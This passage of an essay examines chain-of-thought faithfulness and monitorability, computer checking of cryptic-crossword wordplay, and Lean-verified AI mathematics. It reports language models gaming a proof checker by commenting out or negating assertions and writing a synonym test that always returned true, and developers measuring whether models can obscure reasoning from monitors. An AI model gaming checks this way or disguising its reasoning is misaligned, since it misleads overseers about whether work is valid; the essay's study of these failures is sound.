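The labels are another problem. In the hint tests, a chain of thought counted as faithful if it acknowledged relying on the hint, which a careful reader could check in the text. For the other four datasets, expert annotators decided which chains of thought were faithful. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people can't judge faithfulness by reading, a classifier trained on the experts' labels may learn what looks faithful to them.

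### The newest models

Most of these experiments used small or older models. The best evidence on the newest ones comes from their developers. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. Much of it concerns monitorability, or how well someone reading a chain of thought can detect what the model is doing. METR's experiment showed that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even if it leaves out part of the reasoning.

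The clearest warning came from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). According to Davies and Bearman, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and less faithful reasoning in some situations. OpenAI also found that the model could do far more tasks without any chain of thought. This weakens METR's reassuring result, which no longer covers a task once a model can do it without writing out its reasoning.

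The other developers reported mixed results. Anthropic kept finding unfaithful reasoning in its tests, though less in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, but that the new model's reasoning remained "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation".

Developers have also begun to test whether a model can change or obscure its reasoning when it knows that someone is monitoring it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially better at controlling its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic found a slight increase in this ability in Claude Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon over Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. A model's chain of thought is harder to trust if the model can disguise its reasoning, though it won't necessarily do so.

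Davies and Bearman want developers to report several kinds of faithfulness test together, because each can miss what another catches. Hints can expose reasoning composed to fit an answer, while edits to the written reasoning show whether the model needed it. Rewording the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning can show whether the exact words carried hidden information. None of the three developers reports a full set. Their tests also differ too much to compare whose model is the most faithful, and outsiders can't repeat most of them without access to the raw chains of thought.

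## Programs that check the wordplay of cryptic clues

Finding out whether a model used the derivation it wrote requires an experiment on the model. Checking whether the derivation works should be easier, because the steps are on the page. Some steps in a cryptic clue are simple enough for a computer to check, such as whether CORSET and ESCORT contain the same letters. Others need judgement, such as whether "chaperone" can mean "escort".

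Early programs relied entirely on fixed rules. Andrews and Witteveen (2024), in *Proving that Cryptic Crossword Clue Answers are Correct*, mention a 1979 attempt to devise a formal language for clues, but the clues' wording often didn't fit it. A much later program with hand-written rules solved 8.6% of a large set of clues from *The Times* and *The Telegraph*. Andrews and Witteveen instead use language models to write the wordplay and an ordinary program to check it, much as proof checkers check mathematical proofs.

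### From wordplay to assertions

One example is "Arrived with an artist, to get optical device (6)". The answer is CAMERA, made from CAME ("arrived") and RA ("artist", from the Royal Academy).

The system starts with the clue and a proposed answer. A small language model marks the definition and writes out some wordplay. Andrews and Witteveen had trained it on 5,371 explanations from websites where enthusiasts post solutions. A larger model, one of Google's Gemini models, then rewrites the explanation as a short program in the language Python. The program consists mainly of assertions, which are lines that produce an error if what they state is false. CAMERA needs four:

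1. "Arrived" can mean CAME.
2. RA is an abbreviation for "artist".
3. CAME followed by RA spells CAMERA.
4. "Optical device" can mean CAMERA, which has six letters.

Only the third can be checked by spelling alone. The checker looks up abbreviations and indicators in lists. The later version of the system checks synonyms by trying a thesaurus, then answers from ordinary crosswords, and finally querying a language model.

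If every assertion holds, the checker counts the answer as proved. If one fails, it returns an error message with a hint, and the Gemini model rewrites the program. For example, "Cut up over politician on the French case (7)" is a down clue for EXAMPLE, in which AXE ("cut") is written upwards, followed by MP and LE. In one attempt, the model treated "up" as an indicator for taking first letters, and the error message included a hint that "up" could indicate a reversal. In the 2024 version, the model could rewrite the program up to five times.

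d'Aliberti and Ribeiro asked for similar checks in their crossword instructions, but they left the model to carry them out itself.

### What the checker missed

The checker enforces versions of several of Ximenes's rules. The definition has to match the answer, and the wordplay has to spell it. It doesn't enforce Azed's "nothing else" rule, because it doesn't check whether the explanation has used all the important words in the clue.

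The assertions also don't have to connect with each other. Suppose a model tried to prove that the answer to "Chaperone shredded corset (6)" was ATTEND. It could assert that "chaperone" can mean ATTEND, and that AT followed by TEND spells ATTEND. Both statements are reasonable, but the second has nothing to do with the clue, and neither accounts for "shredded corset". A checker with these two gaps could accept the proof.

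Andrews and Witteveen also list some cruder failures. A model could write the whole program as comments, which Python ignores, so no assertion ran. It could put the assertions behind a condition that was never met. Occasionally, after an error message showed that a statement had failed, the model rewrote the line to assert that the statement was false, which then passed.

The next version required at least two assertions, but this only partly closed these gaps. One of its diagrams shows a supposedly successful proof of EXAMPLE in which the line joining EXA, MP and LE doesn't compare the result with the answer. Python treats any non-empty text as true, so the line would pass no matter which letters it contained.

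Andrews and Witteveen thought the models were unlikely to be exploiting the checker's gaps systematically, because they hadn't trained the models against it. They expected that a model would find the gaps if it were rewarded for every proof that passed.

### True answers against close rivals

The 2024 paper reports a version of the rival-answer test on 100 clues. For each clue, the system tried to prove both the true answer and a wrong answer of the same length. For the wrong answer, it looked for the word closest in meaning to the words the small model had marked as the definition. It then generated five explanations for each answer and tried to turn each one into a proof.

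One clue was "Rudeness about son's computer language (4)". The answer is LISP, in which LIP ("rudeness") goes around S ("son"). The rival answer was RUDE, apparently because the small model had taken "rudeness" as the definition. Its wordplay for RUDE was RUD followed by ASS for "assistant", a word that isn't in the clue. The checker rejected "assistant" as a meaning of ASS and found that RUD and ASS don't spell RUDE. It seems to have accepted RUDE as a meaning of "rudeness", though Ximenes would have objected to a noun defining an adjective.

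Andrews and Witteveen compared the answers by how many proofs succeeded and how many rewrites they took. Depending on the measure and the Gemini model, the true answer did better on 38% to 42% of clues and the rival on 3% to 6%. The other 53% to 59% were draws. The true answer therefore did better on roughly nine in ten of the clues that weren't draws. The results don't distinguish draws in which the checker proved both answers from draws in which it proved neither. The first kind would be more worrying because the checker would be accepting bad wordplay.

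A solver usually has to consider many wrong answers, so even a 5% chance of each one beating the true answer is a problem. If there were 19 wrong answers and their chances were independent, at least one would beat the true answer 62% of the time. Andrews and Witteveen recognised this problem and called their system "a long way from being a reliable oracle".

### Choosing among twenty guesses

*A Reasoning-Based Approach to Cryptic Crossword Clue Solving* (Andrews and Witteveen, 2025) used the checker from their previous paper to solve clues. A model with 9 billion parameters produced 20 guesses for each clue. A second model wrote ten explanations for each different guess, and Gemini 1.5 Flash turned them into programs, with up to two rewrites. If no proof succeeded, the system gave the most common guess.

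The system guesses first and explains afterwards, like the solvers who reverse engineer the wordplay. Andrews and Witteveen chose this order because they had noticed even very capable models tended to settle on an idea early and rarely started again. The system makes 20 guesses and has to look for reasons for each.

The clue "Wader woman has on (5)" shows how checking the wordplay can help. The most common guess was EGRET, a wader, but the model's best explanations for it were strained. One treated REG as "another word for on". HERON, also a wader, can be explained simply as HER ("woman") followed by ON.

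The full system solved 32.5% of 200 test clues. On 1,000 clues, the most common guess alone was right 25.5% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 27.6% of the time. With only 200 clues, the 32.5% has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points, so luck in the choice of clues could explain part of the gain.

Chatterjee (2026), in *DARMOK*, found comments in Andrews and Witteveen's published code that give less encouraging results on a separate set of 200 clues. The most common guess was right on 56 clues, while the guess with the most successful proofs was right on only 28. The full system, which used the most common guess when it had no proof, was also right on 56, so the checker corrected no more answers than it spoiled.

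Chatterjee concludes that simple voting beats the checker by two to one. The comparison is a little unfair, because the checker alone, unlike voting, gives no answer when every proof fails. We can't tell how far to trust a proof without knowing how many answers the checker proved. Still, the comparison shows that the checker couldn't replace voting.

The checker could also lower accuracy. On the easier clues in the test set, the full system got 46.7% right, while choosing the most common guess got 55.3% right. Andrews and Witteveen blame false proofs that led the system to reject good guesses. This is weak evidence, because 46.7% here is only 7 clues out of 15.

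The checker also rejected good answers because their definitions were too loose. In "Found ermine, deer hides damaged (10)", UNDERMINED is hidden in the first three words. "Damaged" is a distant definition of it, but a solver who sees all ten letters in a row will accept it. The checker has to evaluate the synonym without considering how strong the wordplay is.

The right answer was among the 20 guesses only about 45% of the time, which also limited accuracy. Checking the explanations still helped. When Andrews and Witteveen instead chose the answer whose explanation the model gave the highest probability, accuracy fell to 20.5%. They found that the model gave high probabilities to wordplay that was simply worded and completely fictitious.

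### EBRO and ERNE

Chatterjee had looked into the checker while building Darmok, a program for solving whole crosswords. A newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, might write better proofs, so Chatterjee tried it on five clue-answer pairs, two with the right answer and three with a wrong one. The clues came from 18 that an earlier version of Darmok had missed. The model had three attempts at each pair.

All five failed, including both right answers. One right answer was EBRO, the Spanish river, for "Soldiers occupy a position around river (4)". The soldiers are OR, short for "other ranks", and to occupy a position is to BE somewhere. Together they make ORBE, which is reversed ("around") to give EBRO. Gemini instead claimed that E, B, R and O were abbreviations for "engineer", "base", "royal" and "round", none of which is a word in the clue.

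It did better with a wrong answer, the Irish river ERNE. Soldiers can also be RE, for Royal Engineers, which reverses to ER. The model then used NE for "a position". The checker first rejected this because its dictionary didn't list NE as an abbreviation for "position", but the error message listed what NE could stand for, including "north-east". The model's next attempt gave NE as an abbreviation for "North-East". The checker accepted that step, although "North-East" isn't in the clue either. Chatterjee reports that in the end the proof failed only because of faults in its code.

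A Ximenean would have found better grounds for rejecting ERNE. The explanation doesn't use "occupy", and it applies "around" only to the soldiers, even though "a position" comes between the soldiers and "around". If "around" reversed everything before it, RE and NE would give ENER. A checker that required the explanation to take every phrase from the clue and use every word in it would have caught the invented "North-East" and the unused "occupy". Andrews and Witteveen had already listed unused words among their checker's limitations.

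The other right answer was GO SPARE, a British expression for losing one's temper, clued by "Finally snap in rage, so agitated (2,5)". "Finally snap" gives P, and the answer is an anagram of P, RAGE and SO. The whole clue also serves as the definition, an accepted type of clue. This time Gemini found the right wordplay at once. The checker rejected it, partly because its list of operations didn't include taking a last letter. By the third attempt, the model had written its own version of the synonym test, which returned "true" whenever the answer was GO SPARE.

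The model cheated to support a correct answer after the checker had rejected an honest proof. A checker that is too strict about the form of an explanation can push a model towards explanations that pass the check without informing the reader.

Five pairs are far too few to estimate how often any of this happens, especially since the clues were chosen for being hard. Several attempts failed because the model arranged its code in a way the checker couldn't read, which has little to do with crosswords. The checker didn't accept any of the wrong answers, but Chatterjee still gave up on it and relied on agreement between models.

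### What a request for an explanation does

Darmok still prompts models to explain their wordplay, although no program checks the explanations. Chatterjee tested whether asking for them makes any difference.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 each answered 463 clues from 16 *Times* puzzles under several sets of instructions. The full instructions were to give the definition, the type of wordplay, an explanation, a draft answer, a confidence score and a final answer. The shortest were to give only an answer and a confidence score.

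Without the explanation, the models made more mistakes among the answers confident enough for Darmok to consider. The error rate rose from 1.5% to 2.9% for Gemini (from about 5 mistakes to 10) and from 2.4% to 4.3% for Claude (from about 9 to 17). The short instructions also left out other things, such as advice on solving, but removing those separately had no detectable effect.

Gemini also ran out of time less often with the short instructions, on 15% of clues instead of 25%. Chatterjee suggests that a model that has to explain its answer keeps looking for wordplay that works, while one that doesn't is more likely to guess. Asking for reasons can therefore be useful even if nobody reads them.

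Putting the answer before or after the explanation made no detectable difference. Both models reason at length before they write their replies, so they have probably done most of the solving by then. If so, an explanation that appears above the answer doesn't show that the model used it to find the answer.

### A perfect score at the Times championship

Programs have improved quickly at cryptic crosswords. In 2021, a language model trained on 470,000 clues solved only 7.6% of new ones. In late 2024, GPT-4o's 27.6% was a strong result. In Chatterjee's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 71% of 463 clues and Claude Fable 5 solved 81%. Both models worked without crossing letters and had at most two and a half minutes per clue.

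Darmok entered the Times Crossword Championship in 2025 and again in 2026, when it competed outside the official standings. According to PuzzCulture's *Darmok* (2026), in 2025 it finished two of its three semi-final puzzles in seven minutes but stopped with one clue unsolved in the third. On 10 October 2026, it solved all seven puzzles (210 clues) without a mistake and was faster than every human competitor in every round. In the final, it took 6 minutes 52 seconds, while the human champion, Liam Hughes, took 10 minutes 5 seconds.

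Three of the five human finalists failed on the clue "Wolf trap missing its lowest crosspiece? (5)". A trap is a SNARE, and removing the lowest bar of the E turns it into an F. This gives SNARF, which means to wolf down food. Andrews and Witteveen's checker had no operation for cutting a piece off a letter, but all three models that Darmok consulted on individual clues found the answer.

Those models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Darmok provisionally accepts an answer if Gemini proposes it with reasonable confidence or if any two models agree. It holds an answer proposed only by Claude or only by GPT until that answer fits with another already in the grid. Darmok then gives the models the crossing letters for the remaining clues and asks again. GPT-6 Astra works on the whole puzzle in the background and fills any gaps.

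In the final, at least two models proposed the same answer for 22 of the 30 clues. Darmok accepted one answer from Gemini alone, three from Claude with support from crossing answers, and four from Astra. Gemini's servers had slowed badly, so Darmok relied on the other models more than usual.

Under normal conditions, agreement mattered less. Darmok solved 461 of the 463 test clues, and the same number after Chatterjee removed Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol. When Chatterjee instead stopped it from retrying clues with crossing letters, it solved 448. After the championship, Astra solved all seven puzzles on its own, three times each, without mistakes.

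These scores count answers. Darmok also produced an explanation for each clue, but a perfect grid doesn't show that all 210 explanations were right.

### Evidence from crossing letters

A crossing letter is useful evidence because it comes from a different clue. The answer to "Ropes tied tight and put down again (9)" is an anagram of "ropes tied". Both of Darmok's main models at the time answered REPOSITED, which uses the right letters and could plausibly mean "put down again", but the correct answer was REDEPOSIT. The models' agreement was misleading, and a program that checked only the letters would have accepted either word. Crossing answers could separate the two words because they differ in most positions.

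The models did much better when they had some of the answer's letters. With one letter known, they solved 31% to 56% of clues, depending on the model, and with three, 81% to 94%. Some of the improvement came from lists of possible words, which Darmok supplied when 100 or fewer fit the known letters. The clues with more known letters may also have differed in other ways.

Enough crossing letters can make the wordplay almost unnecessary. Andrews and Witteveen tried picking the dictionary word that fitted the known letters and was closest in meaning to the text of the clue. On 200 clues, this crude method found the right answer 62% of the time when half the letters were known and 81% of the time when 70% were known. They point out that a grid following Ximenes's guidelines wouldn't give solvers as many as 70% of the letters.

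If a model proposes an answer without seeing any letters, a later match with three crossing answers is strong evidence for it. The match means less if the model had already seen those three letters, because it would have looked for a word that contains them. Darmok's first round of answers gets the stronger kind of confirmation. Its later rounds use crossing letters, which makes the confirmation somewhat less independent but gives Darmok a much better chance of finding the answer.

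Crossing letters also don't always determine the answer, because in a typical *Times* puzzle between 40% and 50% of the letters in each answer belong to no other word. Chatterjee found that both of Darmok's wrong answers on the test clues differed from the right ones only in such letters. In one case, two models agreed on RABBETS, a term from carpentry, for "Brought into line, book parts rather like Peter or Roger? (7)". The answer is RABBITY, as in Peter Rabbit and Roger Rabbit. B ("book") goes inside A BIT ("rather"), and the result goes inside RY, short for "railway", which is a "line".

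Darmok also attempted ten *Mephisto* puzzles, which use obscure words from *The Chambers Dictionary*, and solved 350 of their 360 clues. Three of its four wrong answers were alternative spellings with the wrong letter in a square that no other answer crossed. For "Urge hounds over area by previously clear space (6)", it gave HOLLOA. The answer is HALLOA, from HALL ("clear space"), O ("over") and A ("area"). A solver can determine the right spelling only from the wordplay, and even then a model can justify the wrong one by defining HOLL as "clear space". HOLL, O and A do spell HOLLOA, so a checker would need a reliable dictionary to reject that explanation.

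Another clue, "Always rounding one up, as rustlers did once over the border (5)", has the answer RIEVE, but Darmok gave REIVE. Both are spellings of an old Scots word for raiding. The solver has to put I inside EVER and reverse letters, and the spelling depends on which step comes first. Chatterjee considers the setter's wording ambiguous. If so, the wrong answer has an equally good derivation, and better checking wouldn't help.

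Sometimes a model gets the derivation right but the answer wrong. After the championship, Chatterjee had Google's Gemini 4 Argon solve the puzzles on its own. One clue was "Setting last of puzzles put out by Times in competition (7)". The competition is CONTEST, and replacing its S (the last letter of "puzzles") with X (the multiplication sign, for "Times") gives CONTEXT. In two separate attempts, the model identified CONTEST and the change from S to X but still answered CONTEST. A single assertion comparing the letters, like the third one for CAMERA, would have caught the mistake both times.

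## Computer-checked proofs and whether the theorem says what was meant

A program that checks wordplay has to consult a thesaurus or another model to decide whether "optical device" can mean CAMERA. Checking a formal proof requires no such judgement, because every term has a definition and every step has to follow a stated rule. A program can therefore check the whole proof.

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory a person could do this by hand, but the check has so many steps that mathematicians use software called a proof assistant. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while working at Microsoft.

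### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains a theorem and its proof, both written in code. Lean expands the proof until every step is explicit, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. Suppose one part of a proof establishes "if P, then Q" and another establishes P. The kernel has a rule for combining them to get Q. If the second part establishes something slightly different from P, the kernel rejects the combination, however obvious the connection seems to a mathematician. The kernel also checks that the proof establishes the theorem as stated.

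The kernel checks only the finished proof, not the author's intentions, so a model can find the steps by guessing, or by working backwards as Ximenes did with BEDLAM. Authors can also cite earlier theorems instead of proving them again. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, contains nearly 300,000 of them, according to Hales.

Readers who trust the kernel don't have to trust the author, so a bug in the kernel is serious. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes one from July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but the kernel accepted it because of the bug. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which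 anything follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

One protection is to use more than one checker, because a false proof that depends on a mistake in one program is less likely to get past another written separately. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) points out that users can export a proof and check it independently. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes one such checker, and work on it uncovered an earlier bug of this kind.

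### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel can't check whether the theorem is the one its author had in mind. Subtraction is a simple example. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number, so the subtraction is "truncated at 0", as Lean's language reference puts it. *Natural numbers*, an older Lean documentation page, includes 5 − 10 = 0 as a theorem.

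The general theorem n − (n + 1) = 0 takes only a few steps. Lean builds subtraction out of "pred", which takes a number to the one before it, with pred 0 defined as 0. Subtracting b + 1 means subtracting b and then applying pred once more:

n − (n + 1) = pred (n − n) = pred 0 = 0

Lean can validly prove that 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers, because it defines their subtraction to give zero whenever the result would be negative. In ordinary arithmetic the answer is −1. Suppose someone wants to show that a shop never makes a loss, and defines its profit as income minus costs, with both as natural numbers. Lean will accept a proof that the profit is never below zero, whatever the shop charges.

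In Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a record of discussions among Lean users, one user calls this a common beginner's "gotcha". Another explains that the author only has to tell Lean to treat the numbers as integers, which can be negative. The theorem about the shop would then fail, as it should.

Truncated subtraction is a public convention, like "flower" for a river in crosswords, and a reader who knows it can tell exactly what the theorem means. The fault is that the author hasn't said what he meant. Afrit allowed setters not to mean what they say because they are trying to mislead the solver, but someone stating a formal theorem doesn't need that freedom.

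Some misstatements are easy to catch. Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his Xena blog about Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's Lean version looks right but leaves out "positive". Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but nobody will be able to prove it.

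A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A compact set of real numbers is closed and bounded, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends.

The faithful version says that some point x in the set has a value at least as high as that of every point y. A second version omits the condition that the set isn't empty and is false because an empty set has no highest point. A third reverses the order of the quantifiers and says that for every y there is an x whose value is at least as high, which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean accepts all three as statements. Trying to prove them would expose the missing condition but not the reversed order, and a careless reader might then cite the trivial theorem as the real one.

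*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) calls this kind of error the number one failure in translating mathematics by machine. Its instructions to the model forbid several ways of making a theorem easier to prove, such as weakening the conclusion or adding conditions that nothing can satisfy. For example, anything can be proved of a number that is both even and odd, because no such number exists. If the model can't prove the intended statement, it has to leave the proof open with "sorry", Lean's word for a missing proof.

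A person can also prevent the model from changing the theorem statement. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists a tool called Comparator that takes the statement from one file and the proof from another. It checks that the proof proves that statement and uses only permitted axioms, so a model can't assume the theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it. The Python checker for crosswords, by contrast, let the model write the assertions it then had to satisfy. With Comparator, someone still has to make sure the original statement is right.

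Checking that a formal statement says what was meant can be a lot of work. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, presents a project in which AI agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The theorem lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries, and its original proof took about a hundred mathematicians several decades. By Buzzard's count, around 5,600 lines contain the definitions needed to understand the statement, and he hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked all of them.

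Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that somebody managed to prove it. This makes sense for a classification, because if a mistake in a definition had removed a group from the list, the theorem would be false. But a successful proof doesn't rule out a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove, as happened in the reversed version of the maximum theorem.

### Translating mathematics into Lean

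Until recently, people did nearly all of this translation. Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and some 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a model had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, producing 13 million lines in 11 days. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to check them, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

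Models may now be better at proving formal statements than at writing them. *FormalTCS* (2026), which built a set of test problems from research in theoretical computer science, found that models were more prone to errors needing expert correction when translating statements into formal language than when writing complete proofs. The models still saved the experts a good deal of work.

It is hard to measure how often a translation changes the meaning, because a theorem can have several correct Lean versions, so a program can't just compare the model's version with an answer key. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collected 227 statements from four university textbooks and checked separately whether Lean accepted each translation and whether it made the same claim as the original. Eighteen of the originals were either false as printed or had lost context when the researchers extracted them. A faithful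 translation of a false statement is also false, so a model that corrects the textbook without flagging the change has failed at translation, even if its version is more useful.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) changes a number in the original theorem and proof and checks whether the Lean version changes to match. A model that reproduces a memorized theorem instead of translating the one it was given would fail this test.

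The proof can change in translation too. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a faulty proof and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The proof had the wrong multiplicities (the number of times each root counts) for some roots. The model worked out the right ones and returned a correct proof. In another example, the original proof was sound, but the model left out one of its main steps, a change of basis, and used a different argument.

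If the Lean proof differs from the original proof, it still shows that the theorem is true, but a reader who asked whether the original proof worked could get the wrong answer. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a correct derivation of 36 + 59 = 95 that wasn't the one it had used. Lean's kernel doesn't compare the steps of the Lean proof with the steps the model gave, so a reader who wants to know whether the model's stated derivation is sound has to compare them.

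Formal proofs don't have to follow the latest or best-known route. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem follows a 1995 account of the original argument rather than the more modern proof that Buzzard was formalising.

### The 722 manuscripts and VP ≠ VNP

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error broke the argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction that failed for the same reason. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements and make other changes. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he suspected people would find more errors.

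About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but Buzzard says none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is weak evidence for Lean, because the three withdrawals go back to a single error, which could easily have fallen by chance among the more than half of manuscripts without code. The better reason to use Lean is that its kernel would reject a sign error that breaks the argument, so a complete formal proof can't contain one.

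But of the 290 theorems that Buzzard counts as having Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Having Lean code doesn't mean that Lean has checked the main theorem, and readers who assume it does are responsible for their own mistake.

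Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, with Lean code, on 23 November. The theorem is about two calculations on a square grid of numbers, or matrix. For a matrix with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices too, the only difference is that some terms in the determinant have a minus sign. There are fast ways to calculate a determinant. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that there are none for the permanent.

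Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains what the companies proved. Anthropic proved that the number of additions and multiplications needed for an n × n matrix grows at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)), for some positive constant c. A polynomial such as n⁵ or n¹⁰⁰ can be written as exp(k log n), where k is the power. Since c(log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n for every k, no polynomial number of operations is enough. OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

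The theorem's one exception is number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are the same in these systems, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate. A formal statement that didn't exclude them would be false, as Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem is without the word "positive".

Aaronson, a computer scientist, thinks Lean certifies these proofs well beyond what journals normally require. He expects critics to seize on any Lean code that deviates slightly from the written version and call the proofs fallacious, and he has lost patience with them. He is right that a deviation alone doesn't show an error, since a Lean proof can reach the same theorem by another route. A deviation in the theorem's statement deserves more attention, because putting two phrases in the wrong order made the maximum theorem trivial.

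In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) noted that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been retracted. He also thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining bugs in Lean to prove something false, though he saw no sign of this happening.

### Checked but not understood

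Ximenes contrasted two reactions a defeated solver might have to the published solution. A solver who says "How stupid I was!" can see that the clue was fair and that he should have solved it. One who says "I really don't see how I could have got that" may accept the answer but feels it was never within his reach.

An AI result from the summer of 2026 is likely to produce the second reaction, even though anyone who knows some algebra can check it. The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A rule's Jacobian is a quantity that shows whether the rule can be reversed near a given point. The conjecture says that if the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, the rule can be reversed as a whole, so that no two inputs give the same output.

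Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, sets out a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable. It turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A short calculation confirms that the Jacobian is −2 everywhere. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term but one is zero, and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first number is then −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4. The second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8, which is 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, also 0. The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) gives the same output. Three inputs share one output, so the rule can't be reversed and the conjecture is false in three dimensions, though it remains open in two.

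Tao calls the check extremely quick, but says that the example, presented this way, looks like "a massive miracle". For the Jacobian to be constant, as many as 1,329 coefficients have to cancel out, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. As with CONSTANTINOPLE, finding the answer is harder than checking it, but an anagram solver knows which letters to rearrange.

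Mathematicians later explained the example in geometric terms, and Tao wrote his own version of the explanation so that as little as possible would seem miraculous. He calls this "digestion". The counterexample was already correct, so his version didn't strengthen the case against the conjecture, but it gave readers some idea of why such an example exists.

Much longer proofs are harder to understand. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had understood it yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for most of her career. In messages he quotes, she says the paper is so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and she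 calls its central construction "some alien craziness". She still thinks there may be a proof with a more natural construction.

The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than 200 days. Aaronson expects the proof to stand, but says that mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years.

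Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. For Hales, the point of mathematics is its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization", which formal proof directly serves. No mathematician can personally verify every result, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as relieving this "trust bottleneck". In the same piece, De Moura says that Lean lets people who have never met work together. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, uses Lean to verify and improve his own papers, and gives instructions for any mathematician with access to a leading AI model to do the same. A mathematician who formalises his own work already understands the proof and also gets it checked.

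Others think proofs are only part of their work. Stange and Harriss (2026), in *Illustration beyond Proof*, give mathematical illustration as an example of the rest. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson found this absurd and imagined G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Ramanujan who had asked for the pages of new identities he sent. But Aaronson too wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics. He has no doubt that people who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's papers could put them to other uses, some of them practical.

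In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are enthusiastic about formal proof but object to formalising everything as fast as possible. They think that a coordinated effort could greatly expand mathematical discovery, but that a badly run one would probably do lasting damage.

The Unique Games proof meets the standard for a checkable derivation even if no human has understood it yet. A mathematician who says "I really don't see how I could have got that" is describing how hard the proof would be to find, which is no reason to doubt it. A crossword solver who says the same may have a real complaint, because a clue, unlike a proof, is supposed to help its reader find the answer.

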